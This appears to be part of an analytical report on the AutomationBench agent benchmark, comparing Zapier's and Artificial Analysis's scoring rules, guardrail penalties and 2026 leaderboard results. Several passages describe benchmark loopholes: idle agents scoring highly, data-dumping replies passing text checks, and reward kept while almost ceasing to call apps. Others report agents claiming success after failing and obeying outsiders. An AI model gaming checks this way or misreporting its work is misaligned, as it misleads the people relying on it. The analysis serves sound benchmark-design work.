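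Tasks Completed and Zapier's headline figure measure nearly the same thing, but the two companies run the models separately. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with a second model taking over the steps it refused, Zapier lists 31.4% and Artificial Analysis lists 32.1%. That gap is within the run-to-run variation Zapier describes as typical.

### Four ways to end the meeting task

The meeting task has four objectives (the new Zoom title and three pieces of text in the Slack message) and seven guardrails. One guardrail is that the calendar event's title must stay unchanged, although Shepard and Salimans list this among the things that "must pass".

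The scores below are a worked illustration, which applies the two rules to the 11 printed assertions. Neither company published them.

| Outcome | Objectives completed | Guardrails broken | Zapier | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is correct | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The Slack message lacks the calendar event's ID | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, and the agent also posts the message in #general | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
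| The agent does nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules give different scores only in the second row. In the third, the agent would otherwise have earned 0.75, but a single extra message reduces its score to zero, the same as an agent that never started. An agent that did everything right but also posted in #general would get zero from both companies too.

### Agents that do nothing

An alternative is to score the run by the share of the 11 assertions that pass. The idle agent would then score 7/11, or 64%, because it breaks no guardrail. The agent in the third row finds the conflict, applies the policy and relabels the right meeting, but it would score 9/11, only 18 points more.

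Zapier has a secondary measure, "partial_credit", that sounds similar. Its leaderboard page defines it as the "fraction of assertions passed" and labels it diagnostic only. EvalScope's guide defines it as the fraction of *scored* assertions that pass, and the word "scored" makes a large difference.

*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses AutomationBench to test a way of improving agents, and describes how the scoring treats assertions that are already true at the start. They are left out of the score unless the agent breaks them, in which case they count as failures. The idle agent in the meeting task therefore gets 0/4, not 7/11. The agent that leaves out an ID and posts in #general gets 3/5, because the broken guardrail is added to the four objectives in the denominator. Under Artificial Analysis's stricter rule, the same agent gets zero.

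Leaving out these assertions doesn't affect Zapier's strict score, because they all passed. But it would close a loophole like the one Prime Intellect described, in which an agent in training kept its reward after almost ceasing to call the apps.

Zhao and colleagues say that, as an exception, a task can keep its negative assertions in the score if the correct behavior is to do nothing. This should rarely matter in the main benchmark, where every task requires a change. Artificial Analysis's formula would divide by zero on a task that requires no change, because the task would have no objectives.

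Other benchmarks have given idle agents high scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The agent should refuse some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. In those cases the database should stay unchanged, and the grader often requires no particular text in the reply. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that tried to help the customers passed 35%. The idle agent passed only 6% of the shop tasks, where fewer requests called for a refusal.

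*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that τ-bench's own scorer passed an empty run, in which the agent did nothing, on 5 of the 115 shop tasks.

In their checklist for benchmark builders, Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out delegated tasks, an idle agent passed none of 397 tasks. Shepard and Salimans don't report such a score, but an idle agent would score exactly zero on AutomationBench-AA because, by definition, every objective is false at the start.

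Because of this protection, AutomationBench has no tasks that are purely about refusing. But a benchmark can test refusals without rewarding agents that do nothing if it requires the agent to record its decision. For example, if the airline's agent had to mark the refund request as denied and enter the reason, an idle agent would fail.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with all the data it could find. It passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the reply. The Slack checks in the meeting task have the same weakness. An agent could post the titles and IDs of all seven meetings to #ops-updates without reading the policy or changing anything in Zoom. It would complete three of the four objectives and break no guardrail, since the only one on Slack concerns which channel gets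 a message. Its AA score would be 0.75, but it would score zero under Zapier's rule because the Zoom title would still be wrong.

### Counting violations

Artificial Analysis publishes three further measures:

- Objectives Completed is the share of objectives that the agent completes, whether or not it breaks a guardrail.
- Average Violations per Task is the number of broken guardrails divided by the number of tasks.
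- Objectives per Violation is the total number of completed objectives divided by the total number of broken guardrails.

Objectives Completed measures how much work a model does before any penalty. On the current leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon on it, though both round to 94%. But Neon has the higher AA score, 79.3% to Carbon's 77.8%.

At launch, Artificial Analysis reported between 0.46 violations per task, for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 1.26, for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus. Gemini 3.5 Flash also had the best ratio of objectives to violations, 15.0, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 13.5. Multiplying the two measures gives the number of objectives a model completed per task:

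- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 15.0 × 0.46 = 6.9
- Claude Opus 4.8: 13.5 × 0.55 = 7.4

Opus completed more objectives and had the higher AA score, but it broke guardrails often enough to have the lower Objectives per Violation. That ratio therefore isn't a substitute for the AA score, though it would interest a company that fears mistakes more than delays.

One task can contain several violations, so a model with a violation rate of 0.46 may have broken guardrails in far fewer than 46% of tasks. Two models that each break ten guardrails over 100 tasks have the same violation rate, even if they lose credit for different numbers of tasks. If the first breaks all ten in a single task, it loses the credit for that task only, while the second loses the credit for ten tasks if it breaks one guardrail in each.

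One mistake can also count more than once. For example, when the agent in the meeting task relabels the strategy session, it breaks two overlapping guardrails.

Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, both small models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b have the lowest violation rates on the current leaderboard. Each has 0.00 violations per task, which after rounding means at most three broken guardrails in 657 tasks. All the leading models had far higher rates at launch.

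These models probably have low violation rates because they rarely get as far as changing any data, or change very little. An agent can break a guardrail only by changing something, so an agent that did nothing would match them. A low violation rate is therefore informative only for a model that also completes a large share of its objectives. The ratio of completed objectives to broken guardrails can mislead in the same way. A model that completed 40 objectives and broke one guardrail would have a ratio of 40, well above Gemini 3.5 Flash's 15.0, and a model that broke none would have no ratio.

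### Whether unfinished work should count

Shepard and Salimans give no partial credit because "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows." Someone has to find out what the agent left undone, which can take as long as doing the job. Agents make this check harder by reporting success when they have failed. A half-finished job can be worse than an untouched one. Suppose the agent in the meeting task posts a perfect summary, but its request to Zoom fails and it doesn't notice. Everyone in #ops-updates reads that the product review has been relabeled when it hasn't, and the run still gets an AA score of 0.75.

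The agent whose only mistake was leaving the calendar event's ID out of the message gets the same score. Most managers would accept that work, perhaps without noticing the omission. Zapier's rule scores this second agent too low, and Artificial Analysis's rule scores the first too high.

The problem is that all objectives in a task have the same weight. Three of the four objectives here concern one Slack message, so an agent that relabels the right meeting but forgets to post the message gets only 0.25, although it has done the harder part. Each part of the job counts according to how many checks the task's writer wrote for it, regardless of how much it matters.

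The main argument for partial credit is that it separates models that would otherwise have similar scores. In *Occamy-1.0*, the Accio Team (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter model it had trained for office work, along with several others, on the 600 public tasks. The team used the strict pass rate as its main result, but also reported Zapier's partial credit because the strict rate "hides most of the movement between checkpoints" (successive versions of a model during training).

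| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Nex-N2-mini | 5.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.5% | 39.4% |
| Occamy-1.0 | 27.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5% | 81.2% |

These figures aren't AA scores, because breaking a guardrail lowers Zapier's partial credit without reducing it to zero. They do support the case for partial credit among the lowest-ranked models. Agents-A1 and Nex-N2-mini are only 3.5 points (21 tasks) apart in completed tasks, but 13.2 points apart in partial credit. At the top of the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max tie on partial credit, while the strict rate puts GPT-5.6 Sol two points ahead. Partial credit was therefore most useful when nearly every model failed nearly every task, as in April 2026, and it matters less as models improve.

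The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed more tasks than Occamy-1.0, but its partial-credit score was 9.4 points lower. On the tasks they didn't complete, Occamy-1.0 averaged 57% of the credit and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. On these figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro is the better choice for a company that wants an agent to work unattended. If an employee is going to check and finish the work, Occamy-1.0 might save more time, provided the employee can easily see what is missing.

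For AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis publishes both a strict success rate and a score with partial credit, but only the partial-credit score counts toward the Intelligence Index. For EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, another of its tests in which agents work in business software and a program checks the final databases, it reports a strict success rate without partial credit.

### The price of one violation

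Artificial Analysis and Zapier both give zero to a task in which the agent breaks a guardrail. This is easy to defend when the agent sends a customer's details to the wrong people or alters the wrong account, but harder when it posts a harmless summary in a second Slack channel.

The penalty also depends on which guardrails the task's writer included. In the Meridian task, where the agent records a sale and notifies the right team, the agent loses all credit if it also sends an unnecessary notice to the general sales team. But it loses no credit for marking the two similarly named deals as won, because none of the listed assertions checks for that.

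An agent that is equally careful on every task is also more likely to commit a violation on tasks with more guardrails. If it has a 2% chance of breaking each guardrail, independently of the others, it would avoid violations 87% of the time on a task with seven guardrails and 75% of the time on a task with 14.

With this penalty and partial credit, an agent can score higher on average by stopping early. Suppose it has completed three of four objectives, and its attempt at the last will either succeed or break a guardrail. If it stops, its AA score is 0.75. If it continues and the chance of breaking the guardrail is *r*, its expected score is 1 − *r*, which is higher than 0.75 only if *r* is below 25%. Under Zapier's rule, stopping scores zero, so continuing can't lower its score.

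The standing instructions that EvalScope reproduces don't mention either rule, so this probably has little effect on how models behave in the test. It could matter if a developer used the AA formula as a training reward, because the model might learn to leave risky steps undone. In an office, that would often be the right choice as long as the agent told someone, but neither rule gives credit for doing so.

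*EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle office email, gets around equal weights by letting its writers mark assertions as critical. To pass, an agent must score at least 0.5 overall and satisfy every critical assertion. By comparison, Artificial Analysis treats every guardrail as critical, but no objective. If the Zoom title in the meeting task were critical, the agent that announced a change it hadn't made would fail, and the one that left out an ID would pass.

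The drawback is the extra work and judgment. *EmailBench* has 258 fixed assertions, and AutomationBench-AA has nearly 12,000. Someone would have to decide which of the objectives among them really matter, and people would disagree. A program can separate objectives from guardrails without that judgment by running every check once before the agent starts.

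## What the first results showed

In April 2026, the best model on Zapier's leaderboard completed 9.9% of the tasks. In July, the best model on Artificial Analysis's new leaderboard scored 48.6%. Most of the rise comes from the change in the scoring rule, though models also improved over those three months.

### Zapier's scores in April

Shepard and Salimans included six results in their paper. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks completed. It shows what a company would have spent on model use for each finished task, including the cost of failed runs.

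| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 9.9% | $1.80 | $18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 9.6% | $0.54 | $6 |
| GPT 5.4 (high) | 7.6% | $1.93 | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 5.3% | $1.81 | $34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | $0.18 | $12 |
| GPT 5.4 (no reasoning) | 1.2% | $0.19 | $16 |

The words in parentheses are reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. GPT 5.4 completed about six times as many tasks at the high setting as with reasoning switched off, at ten times the cost.

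Opus 4.7 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.3 points, or about two tasks, so they were effectively tied. Gemini cost less than a third as much. Sonnet 4.6 cost more per task than Opus at every effort level because it wrote much more text, and it completed fewer tasks.

A finished task would actually cost more than $6, because nine in ten runs failed, usually with the agent reporting success, and someone would have had to find the one that succeeded.

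### Different models, different tasks

Although Opus and Gemini completed almost the same number of tasks, they were mostly different tasks. Shepard and Salimans measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tasks that both models completed divided by the number that at least one of them completed:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of tasks Opus completed and B is the set Gemini completed. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tasks. For Opus and Gemini it was 0.17.

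If the private set had 657 tasks in April, as it does now, Opus completed about 65 and Gemini about 63. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed, which leaves about 19 in common:

19 ÷ (65 + 63 − 19) = 19 ÷ 109 = 0.17

Two unrelated models with these pass rates would both complete about six of the same tasks by chance, for a similarity of 0.05. The actual overlap was three times as large, so some tasks were easier for both models. Still, each model completed more than 40 tasks that the other failed, which is hard to explain if the tasks differ only in difficulty. Shepard and Salimans argue that the benchmark has several kinds of difficulty, and that a model can't master it with a single improvement.

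The results don't show, though, how much overlap there is between the tasks a model completes in one run and in another. Zapier's 1% figure for run-to-run variation is for the total score, and a model could get the same total twice by completing different tasks. If two Opus runs shared only half of their completed tasks, much of the difference between the tasks Opus and Gemini completed would be luck.

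Either model alone completed 10% of the tasks. An office that knew which of the two to use for each task would have completed about 17%, but it would need a way to choose the model in advance or to check both results afterwards.

### The July leaderboard

The top score on Zapier's leaderboard changed several times before July. In *How to automate Gemini with Zapier*, published in May, Zapier (2026) called Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest-scoring model it had tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then set a record of 15.5%, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 17.4% two weeks later, according to *Claude Fable 5 is the new top score on AutomationBench*, a collection of social media posts from June. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, also lists 17.4% for Fable 5.

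Artificial Analysis launched AutomationBench-AA on July 6 with these leading results, and gave costs and violation rates for only some of the models:

| Model | AA score | Cost per task | Guardrail violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 48.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 48.5% | nearly $1.50 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | $0.49 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 42.1% | $1.32 | 0.66 |
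| GLM-5.2 (max) | 27.8% | – | – |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models. It was about 21 points behind the leaders.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored only a tenth of a point apart, which is less than the credit for a single task. On about 18% of tasks, Fable handed part of the work to Opus because of a safety filter. Artificial Analysis thinks this is probably why Fable gained so little over Opus, but it didn't publish a run without the filter to confirm this.

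### Why 9.9% didn't become 48.6%

Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% in April, measured as the share of tasks completed. Fable 5 scored 48.6% in July, but that score includes partial credit, so the almost fivefold difference doesn't measure progress over those three months.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested under both rules, so its results show how much the difference matters. It completed 9.6% of the tasks in April. In July, Artificial Analysis placed it about ten points above GLM-5.2, so its AA score must have been around 38%, roughly four times the April figure.

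Fable 5's two scores allow a rough division of the rise:

- From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, under Zapier's strict rule: 9.9% to 17.4%, or 7.5 points.
- From Zapier's strict rule to the AA score, for Fable 5: 17.4% to 48.6%, or 31.2 points.

About four-fifths of the apparent improvement therefore came with the change of leaderboard. This share is approximate because the two companies ran Fable separately and Zapier may have changed some tasks between April and July.

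If Opus 4.8 also completed 15.5% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's run, its extra points came from partial credit on the rest. It must have averaged 0.39 on those unfinished tasks to reach 48.5%, even though some of them got zero for a broken guardrail.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Fable 5's score was 81% higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's under the strict rule but about 28% higher on the AA score. The strict rule makes progress look faster here because it gives no credit for the partial work the older model could already do.

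### Broken guardrails

Fable 5 completed 73% of its objectives but scored only 48.6%, probably mostly because it received no credit for objectives it completed in tasks where it broke a guardrail. If it completed about the same share of objectives in those tasks as in the rest, it broke at least one guardrail in roughly a third of all tasks.

Every model that Artificial Analysis evaluated at launch broke some rules. The totals ranged from about 300 violations over the whole test for Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.46 per task) to about 830 for Qwen3.7 Plus (1.26 per task). GLM-5.2, the best open-weights model, had a substantially higher rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro and was also behind in work completed.

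Artificial Analysis summarizes this as "Every model breaks business rules," though an agent can also break a guardrail for reasons that have little to do with company policy. In the meeting task, an agent breaks a guardrail if it ignores the policy and relabels the strategy session because a partner asked it to, but also if it confuses two records and relabels the 15:00 partner meeting.

The launch figures don't separate errors caused by confusion between records from those caused by following outsiders' instructions. A company might address the confusion with cleaner data or a confirmation step before the agent changes anything, but an agent that takes orders from outsiders needs tighter limits on whose instructions it follows.

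### Finance was the hardest function

Across the models at launch, agents completed about a third of the objectives in Finance tasks and about 60% of those in Support and Operations. These figures exclude guardrails, so stricter guardrails in Finance can't explain the gap.

Artificial Analysis didn't explain the gap. Finance tasks may depend more on chains of calculation, where one wrong input makes every later result wrong. In the Meridian task, a sales task that includes a currency conversion, an agent that uses the old exchange rate gets the amount wrong in both required emails, and so fails two objectives with one mistake. Or Zapier may have put more traps in the Finance tasks, in which case finance work in an office would be no harder to automate than support work.

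The launch average covers weak models as well as strong ones, so it may be a poor guide to the best agent a company could buy. It is also out of date. On Zapier's current leaderboard, the best result is 65% of tasks completed in Finance and 46% in Support. These figures are for top models under the strict rule, so they aren't directly comparable with the launch averages, but the July result is no longer a good reason to avoid finance automation.

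### The price of a run

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 scored half a point apart, too small a gap to call either one better. Flash cost $0.49 per task, about 37% of GPT-5.5's $1.32. Opus 4.8 scored about six points higher than Flash and cost roughly three times as much.

Whether those six points are worth another dollar depends on how much a mistake costs. If an employee spends ten minutes repairing a failed task, the wages will exceed the price of the run, so a small improvement in reliability can save more than it costs. But Flash also had the lower violation rate, so a company worried mainly about damage to its records had little reason to pay more for Opus.

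The cheapest models, including DeepSeek V4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.7 Plus, cost less than five cents per task. Qwen3.7 Plus also had the highest violation rate, at more than one broken guardrail per task. Correcting those violations would probably have cost a business far more than it saved in fees.

These prices depend partly on how repeated text is counted. An agent's software normally resends the record of the run so far to the model on every turn, so a long run contains a lot of repeated text. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. Artificial Analysis estimates this discount from each model's typical cache use, while Shepard and Salimans say only that they average the token cost per task.

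That may be why another comparison ranks Opus and GPT-5.5 in the opposite order on cost. The post *Claude Fable 5 is the new top score on AutomationBench* puts Fable's cost per task at 17% more than Opus's and about half of GPT-5.5's. Opus would then cost less than half as much as GPT-5.5, whereas in Artificial Analysis's figures it costs slightly more. The post gives no method, so Artificial Analysis's figures are the better guide, but a buyer choosing between models this close should first measure the cost on its own workload. Flash's advantage over GPT-5.5 is large enough that it would probably remain if the cache were treated differently.

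### Turns, tool calls and persistence

Shepard and Salimans counted how much their agents did, as did Artificial Analysis. The April figures come from Zapier's runs, and the July figures come from Artificial Analysis's.

| Model | Date | Turns per task | Tool calls per task | Calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 12.6 | 29.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT 5.4 (high) | April | 15.4 | 43.9 | 2.9 |
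| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 21.8 | 35.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | July | 14 | 35 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | July | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.3 (high) | July | 13 | – | – |

The two Opus models worked in much the same way. GPT-5.5 took about ten more turns than GPT-5.4 but made only five more calls, so it made fewer calls per turn and had more chances to check results before its next step.

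Artificial Analysis calls Opus 4.8 "more deliberate" than GPT-5.5, citing its lower rate of guardrail violations, 0.55 per task against 0.66. That description is an interpretation, and Opus had the higher rate per tool call, with one violation every 64 calls against one every 74 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have had more violations per task simply because it made more calls. Neither rate shows which model is more careful, because only a call that changes data can break a guardrail, and most calls probably only search or read. A fair comparison would count violations per change.

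Zapier and Artificial Analysis both credit persistence for good results. Zapier attributed Gemini 3.5 Flash's record in May to the model's habit of thinking harder and calling more tools until it had finished. This is plausible because agents often fail by giving up on a search or stopping partway through a list. But the number of turns is a poor measure of persistence. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly twice as many turns as Opus 4.7 and completed slightly fewer tasks. In July, GPT-5.5 took 11 more turns than Opus 4.8 and scored six points lower.

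An anecdote in *Claude Fable 5 is the new top score on AutomationBench* suggests why. Two models attempted a task with a broken API. Fable 5 tried the API once, looked for the data in other connected tools, and finished the task. GPT-5.5 retried the same endpoint 22 times. This was a single task, described in a post promoting Fable's result, so it is weak evidence of how the models usually behave, but it shows how an agent can make many calls without getting closer to the answer.

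xAI's Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns of any model at launch and did worse than models that kept going for longer. Artificial Analysis describes this as "consistent with declaring tasks complete prematurely". The cautious wording is appropriate, because Opus 4.8 averaged only one turn more than Grok and nearly topped the leaderboard. Grok may have stopped too early, searched for the wrong things, or misread what it found. Finding out which would require comparing its closing messages with the data it left behind, as Shepard and Salimans did for three of the April models.

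## How scores rose between July and December 2026

The best AA score rose from 48.6% in early July to 79.3% in late November, and the share of tasks that the best model fully completed more than tripled. The lead passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Google.

| Date | Model | AA score | Objectives completed | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Fable 5 | 48.6% | 73% | 17.4% |
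| September | GPT-6 Astra | 68.5% | – | 41.6% |
| Late November | Gemini 4 Neon | 79.3% | 94% | 56.3% |

The 17.4% and 56.3% come from Zapier's own runs, and the other figures come from Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis gave no version number for the benchmark in July, so changes to the tasks may explain some of the rise up to September. They are unlikely to explain the 11-point rise since then, because the benchmark was at version 1.0.6 in September and still is.

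### A place in the Intelligence Index

On September 7, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking, the bank support test, with AutomationBench-AA in version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, at the same 5% weight. The swap raised the combined weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%.

Artificial Analysis had planned the change for version 5 and brought it forward. In a post about the new version, it said it wanted to make the Index closer to real-world problems, harder to game, and less saturated. A test is saturated when the top models all score so high that it no longer separates them.

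Saturation is the weakest of these reasons for choosing AutomationBench-AA, because GPT-6 Astra already scored 68.5% when the benchmark joined the Index, and the best score rose by another 11 points in under three months. τ³-Banking had itself joined the Index only in June.

The benchmark counts for 5% of the Index, so Astra's AA score of 68.5% contributed 3.4 points to its Index total of 53. Its share of fully completed tasks, a stricter measure, would have contributed 2.1 points. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 9.5 percentage points on that measure, which is worth about half a point on the Index. The two models tied for first place on the Index, so half a point could have affected their ranking.

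In October, version 5 removed several older tests and gave four categories equal weight. AutomationBench-AA kept its 5% weight, and Artificial Analysis renamed its category from Agents to Knowledge Work.

Index totals are a poor record of progress over these months because the mix of tests changed three times in September and October, with versions 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0. Raschka (2026) explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so his gallery of model designs keeps the totals for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields.

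### September's results on both measures

In September, Artificial Analysis announced AA scores for three models and the share of tasks fully completed by three models, but it gave both figures only for Astra.

| Model | AA score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 68.5% | 41.6% |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 66.7% | not announced |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 62.2% | not announced |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max, with fallback) | below Astra's | 32.1% |
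| Claude Opus 5 (max) | not announced | 28.3% |

Astra led on both measures. The order of the other models is uncertain, but the two scoring formulas show what that order depends on.

Astra earned an average credit of 0.46 on the tasks it didn't complete. If xAI's Grok 4.6 averaged the same, its AA score implies that it completed about 38% of the tasks, more than Fable 5.1. If Grok averaged more than 0.51, it completed fewer tasks than Fable 5.1. Both are plausible, so Grok could rank second, third or lower among these models by tasks fully completed.

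In the November results, Gemini 4 Carbon is a fraction of a point ahead of Gemini 4 Neon on objectives completed. Neon is 1.5 points ahead on the AA score because Carbon lost more credit for breaking guardrails.

### What Gemini 4 Neon's three figures mean

On November 29, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3% on its highest reasoning effort setting and 79.2% on the next one down. That difference is less than the credit for one task, so the extra effort produced no measurable gain.

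On Zapier's leaderboard, the best strict pass rate in late November was 56.32%, or 370 of the 657 tasks. Neon achieved this score too, since no other model's best results in the six business functions add up to 370.

Neon completed 94% of objectives, had an AA score of 79.3% and fully completed 56% of tasks. The gap of about 15 points between the first two figures is roughly the credit Neon lost for breaking guardrails, equal to full credit on about 97 tasks. This estimate is approximate because Objectives Completed may count all objectives together, while the AA score is an average of task scores. Runs that ended in an error also get zero, which could explain some of the gap.

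Neon broke a guardrail in about 16% of tasks if it completed 94% of the objectives in those tasks, as it did overall. If it completed only 80%, the share was about 18%.

The second gap, 23 points, is partial credit for tasks in which Neon broke no guardrail but left something unfinished. With the 16% estimate, the results divide like this:

| Outcome | Share of tasks | Contribution to the AA score |
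|---|---|---|
| Everything done, no guardrail broken | 56% | 56 points |
| Something unfinished, no guardrail broken | 28% | 23 points |
| At least one guardrail broken | 16% | 0 points |

The shares combine results from runs by two companies, possibly at different effort settings, so they could be off by a few points. On the tasks it didn't finish, Neon averaged about 0.82, equivalent to missing about two objectives on a task with ten.

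By the same subtraction, Claude Fable 5 lost 24 points to broken guardrails in July. The leading AA score has risen by 31 points since then. About 21 of those points come from the newer model completing more objectives, and about 10 from it losing less credit to broken guardrails.

In July, the leader lost 27 points for work it hadn't done and 24 for breaking guardrails. Neon loses 6 and 15, so most of its shortfall now comes from guardrail violations. In an office, Neon would do nearly everything requested, but in about one task out of six it would also change or send something it shouldn't. That would be hard to accept in an agent that works unattended, even though some of the violations are probably harmless.

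### Business functions

Zapier publishes the best strict result in each business function. The percentages imply 117 tasks in sales, 120 each in finance and human resources, and 100 in each of the other three functions, for a total of 657.

| Function | Tasks | Best in mid-November | Best in early December | Leader in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 100 | 64% | 68% | Gemini 4 Neon |
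| Operations | 100 | 68% | 68% | Gemini 4 Neon, tied with Carbon |
| Finance | 120 | 60% | 65% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 117 | 58% | 59% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 100 | 46% | 46% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Human resources | 120 | 39% | 43% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Finance was the hardest function in July, with about a third of its objectives completed, but by December the best finance result was 19 points above the best support result. The July and December figures measure different things, so they don't show that agents got better at finance and worse at support. In July, Artificial Analysis averaged over all the models it had tested, counted individual objectives and ignored guardrails. Zapier's December figures are for the best model in each function and count only tasks in which every scored assertion passes.

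Two functions can swap ranks when the measure changes, even if the agents stay the same. For example, an agent that breaks no guardrails might complete nine of ten objectives in every support task, while in finance it completes all ten objectives in half of the tasks and none in the other half.

| Function | Objectives completed | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 90% | 0% |
| Finance | 50% | 50% |

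Finance tasks may be a little like this if they depend on chains of calculation, because an agent that gets the chain right may have little else to do. Support tasks may have more small, separate requirements, or more guardrails. Models have also improved at finance, where the best strict result rose by five points in the second half of November alone. The published figures don't show how much of the reversal came from that improvement and how much from the change of measure.

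A company that used the best-scoring model in each department would complete 381 tasks, only 11 more than with Neon alone. That gain is probably overstated, because it depends on choosing the winners after seeing the results, and some of them won by a single task. The case for a second model is clearest in human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra completed five more tasks than the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon.

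A lower effort setting sometimes produces the best result. Neon's finance result came from its medium setting, and its operations result came from its low setting. Each function has only 100 or 120 tasks, so a difference of one or two tasks between settings could easily be luck. Still, paying for more reasoning may not help with every kind of work.

Artificial Analysis also uses AutomationBench-AA outside the Intelligence Index. *Comparison of Models* lists it as one of the five tests in the company's Finance & Accounting Index.

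### Open-weights models

In July, the best open-weights model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with an AA score of 27.8%. In September, its successor GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%, almost 14 points above July's top score, which was a closed model's. The gap between the best open-weights model and the leader shrank from about 21 points to 6.

GLM-5.3 trailed Astra by more on the overall Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points and Astra 53. The model may be particularly good at office workflows, or Z.ai may have trained it on tasks similar to Zapier's public ones. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and testing the models on a company's own workflows would be more informative than either leaderboard.

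Neon's November score is 17 points above GLM-5.3's in September. The models differ in age, so this gap probably overstates how far behind the best open-weights models are.

### The cost of a completed task

By late November, Zapier's top result completed 56.3% of the tasks at a cost of $1.69 per task. The top result in April completed a tenth of the tasks and cost slightly more per task. The cost per completed task was therefore about $3 in November, down from $18 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in April.

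The second-best run in November was much better value. It completed 54.34% of tasks at $0.88 per task attempted, or about $1.60 per task completed. Over all 657 tasks, the top run cost about $530 more and completed 13 more tasks, or about $41 for each extra task. That could be worth paying if an employee needs an hour to repair a failed task, but most offices would be better off with the cheaper run.

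Zapier ranks models at their standard prices, although Google was temporarily charging half price for Gemini 4 Argon. At its high setting, Argon completed 51.29% of tasks and cost $1.70 per task at the standard price, or $0.85 with the discount. Without the discount, it cost as much as Neon and completed fewer tasks. The discount brought its cost to about $1.70 per completed task, close to the second-best result.

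Someone also has to check the results to find the 287 tasks that the best agent failed, and five minutes of an employee's time per result could easily cost more than running the agent.

### How much room is left

Neon's AA score is 20.7 points short of perfect. Because the test makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, a perfect score would raise Neon's total by only about one point. Google holds the top three results on AutomationBench-AA, which are within 1.5 points of each other. The test still separates strong models from weak ones, but it contributes less and less to the ranking at the top.

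The strict measure has more room to rise, with 44% of tasks still unfinished or failed because of a violation. An agent with a 94% chance of completing each objective, independently of the others, would complete all ten objectives in a task only 54% of the time. To complete all ten 90% of the time, it would need a 99% chance on each. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a model can be nearly perfect on individual objectives and still fail a large share of tasks.

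Even on this harder measure, the share of tasks that the best model failed fell from 83% in June to 44% in late November. The gap between the best AA score and 100% shrank faster, from 51 points in July to 21. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion each month, the best AA score would pass 90% around the end of March 2027. But a few months of data are too little for a reliable forecast, and the last points may be harder to gain.

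Some points may be impossible to gain, because Zapier's hint experiments don't establish that every request is clear enough for an agent without hints. Support is the first place to look for unclear requests, because its best result stayed at 46% when Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra joined the leaderboard, while the best results in finance and human resources rose by four or five points. One round of releases is weak evidence, though, and support tasks may be hard in a way that these models didn't improve on. Zapier could find out by having people attempt the support tasks that every model fails.

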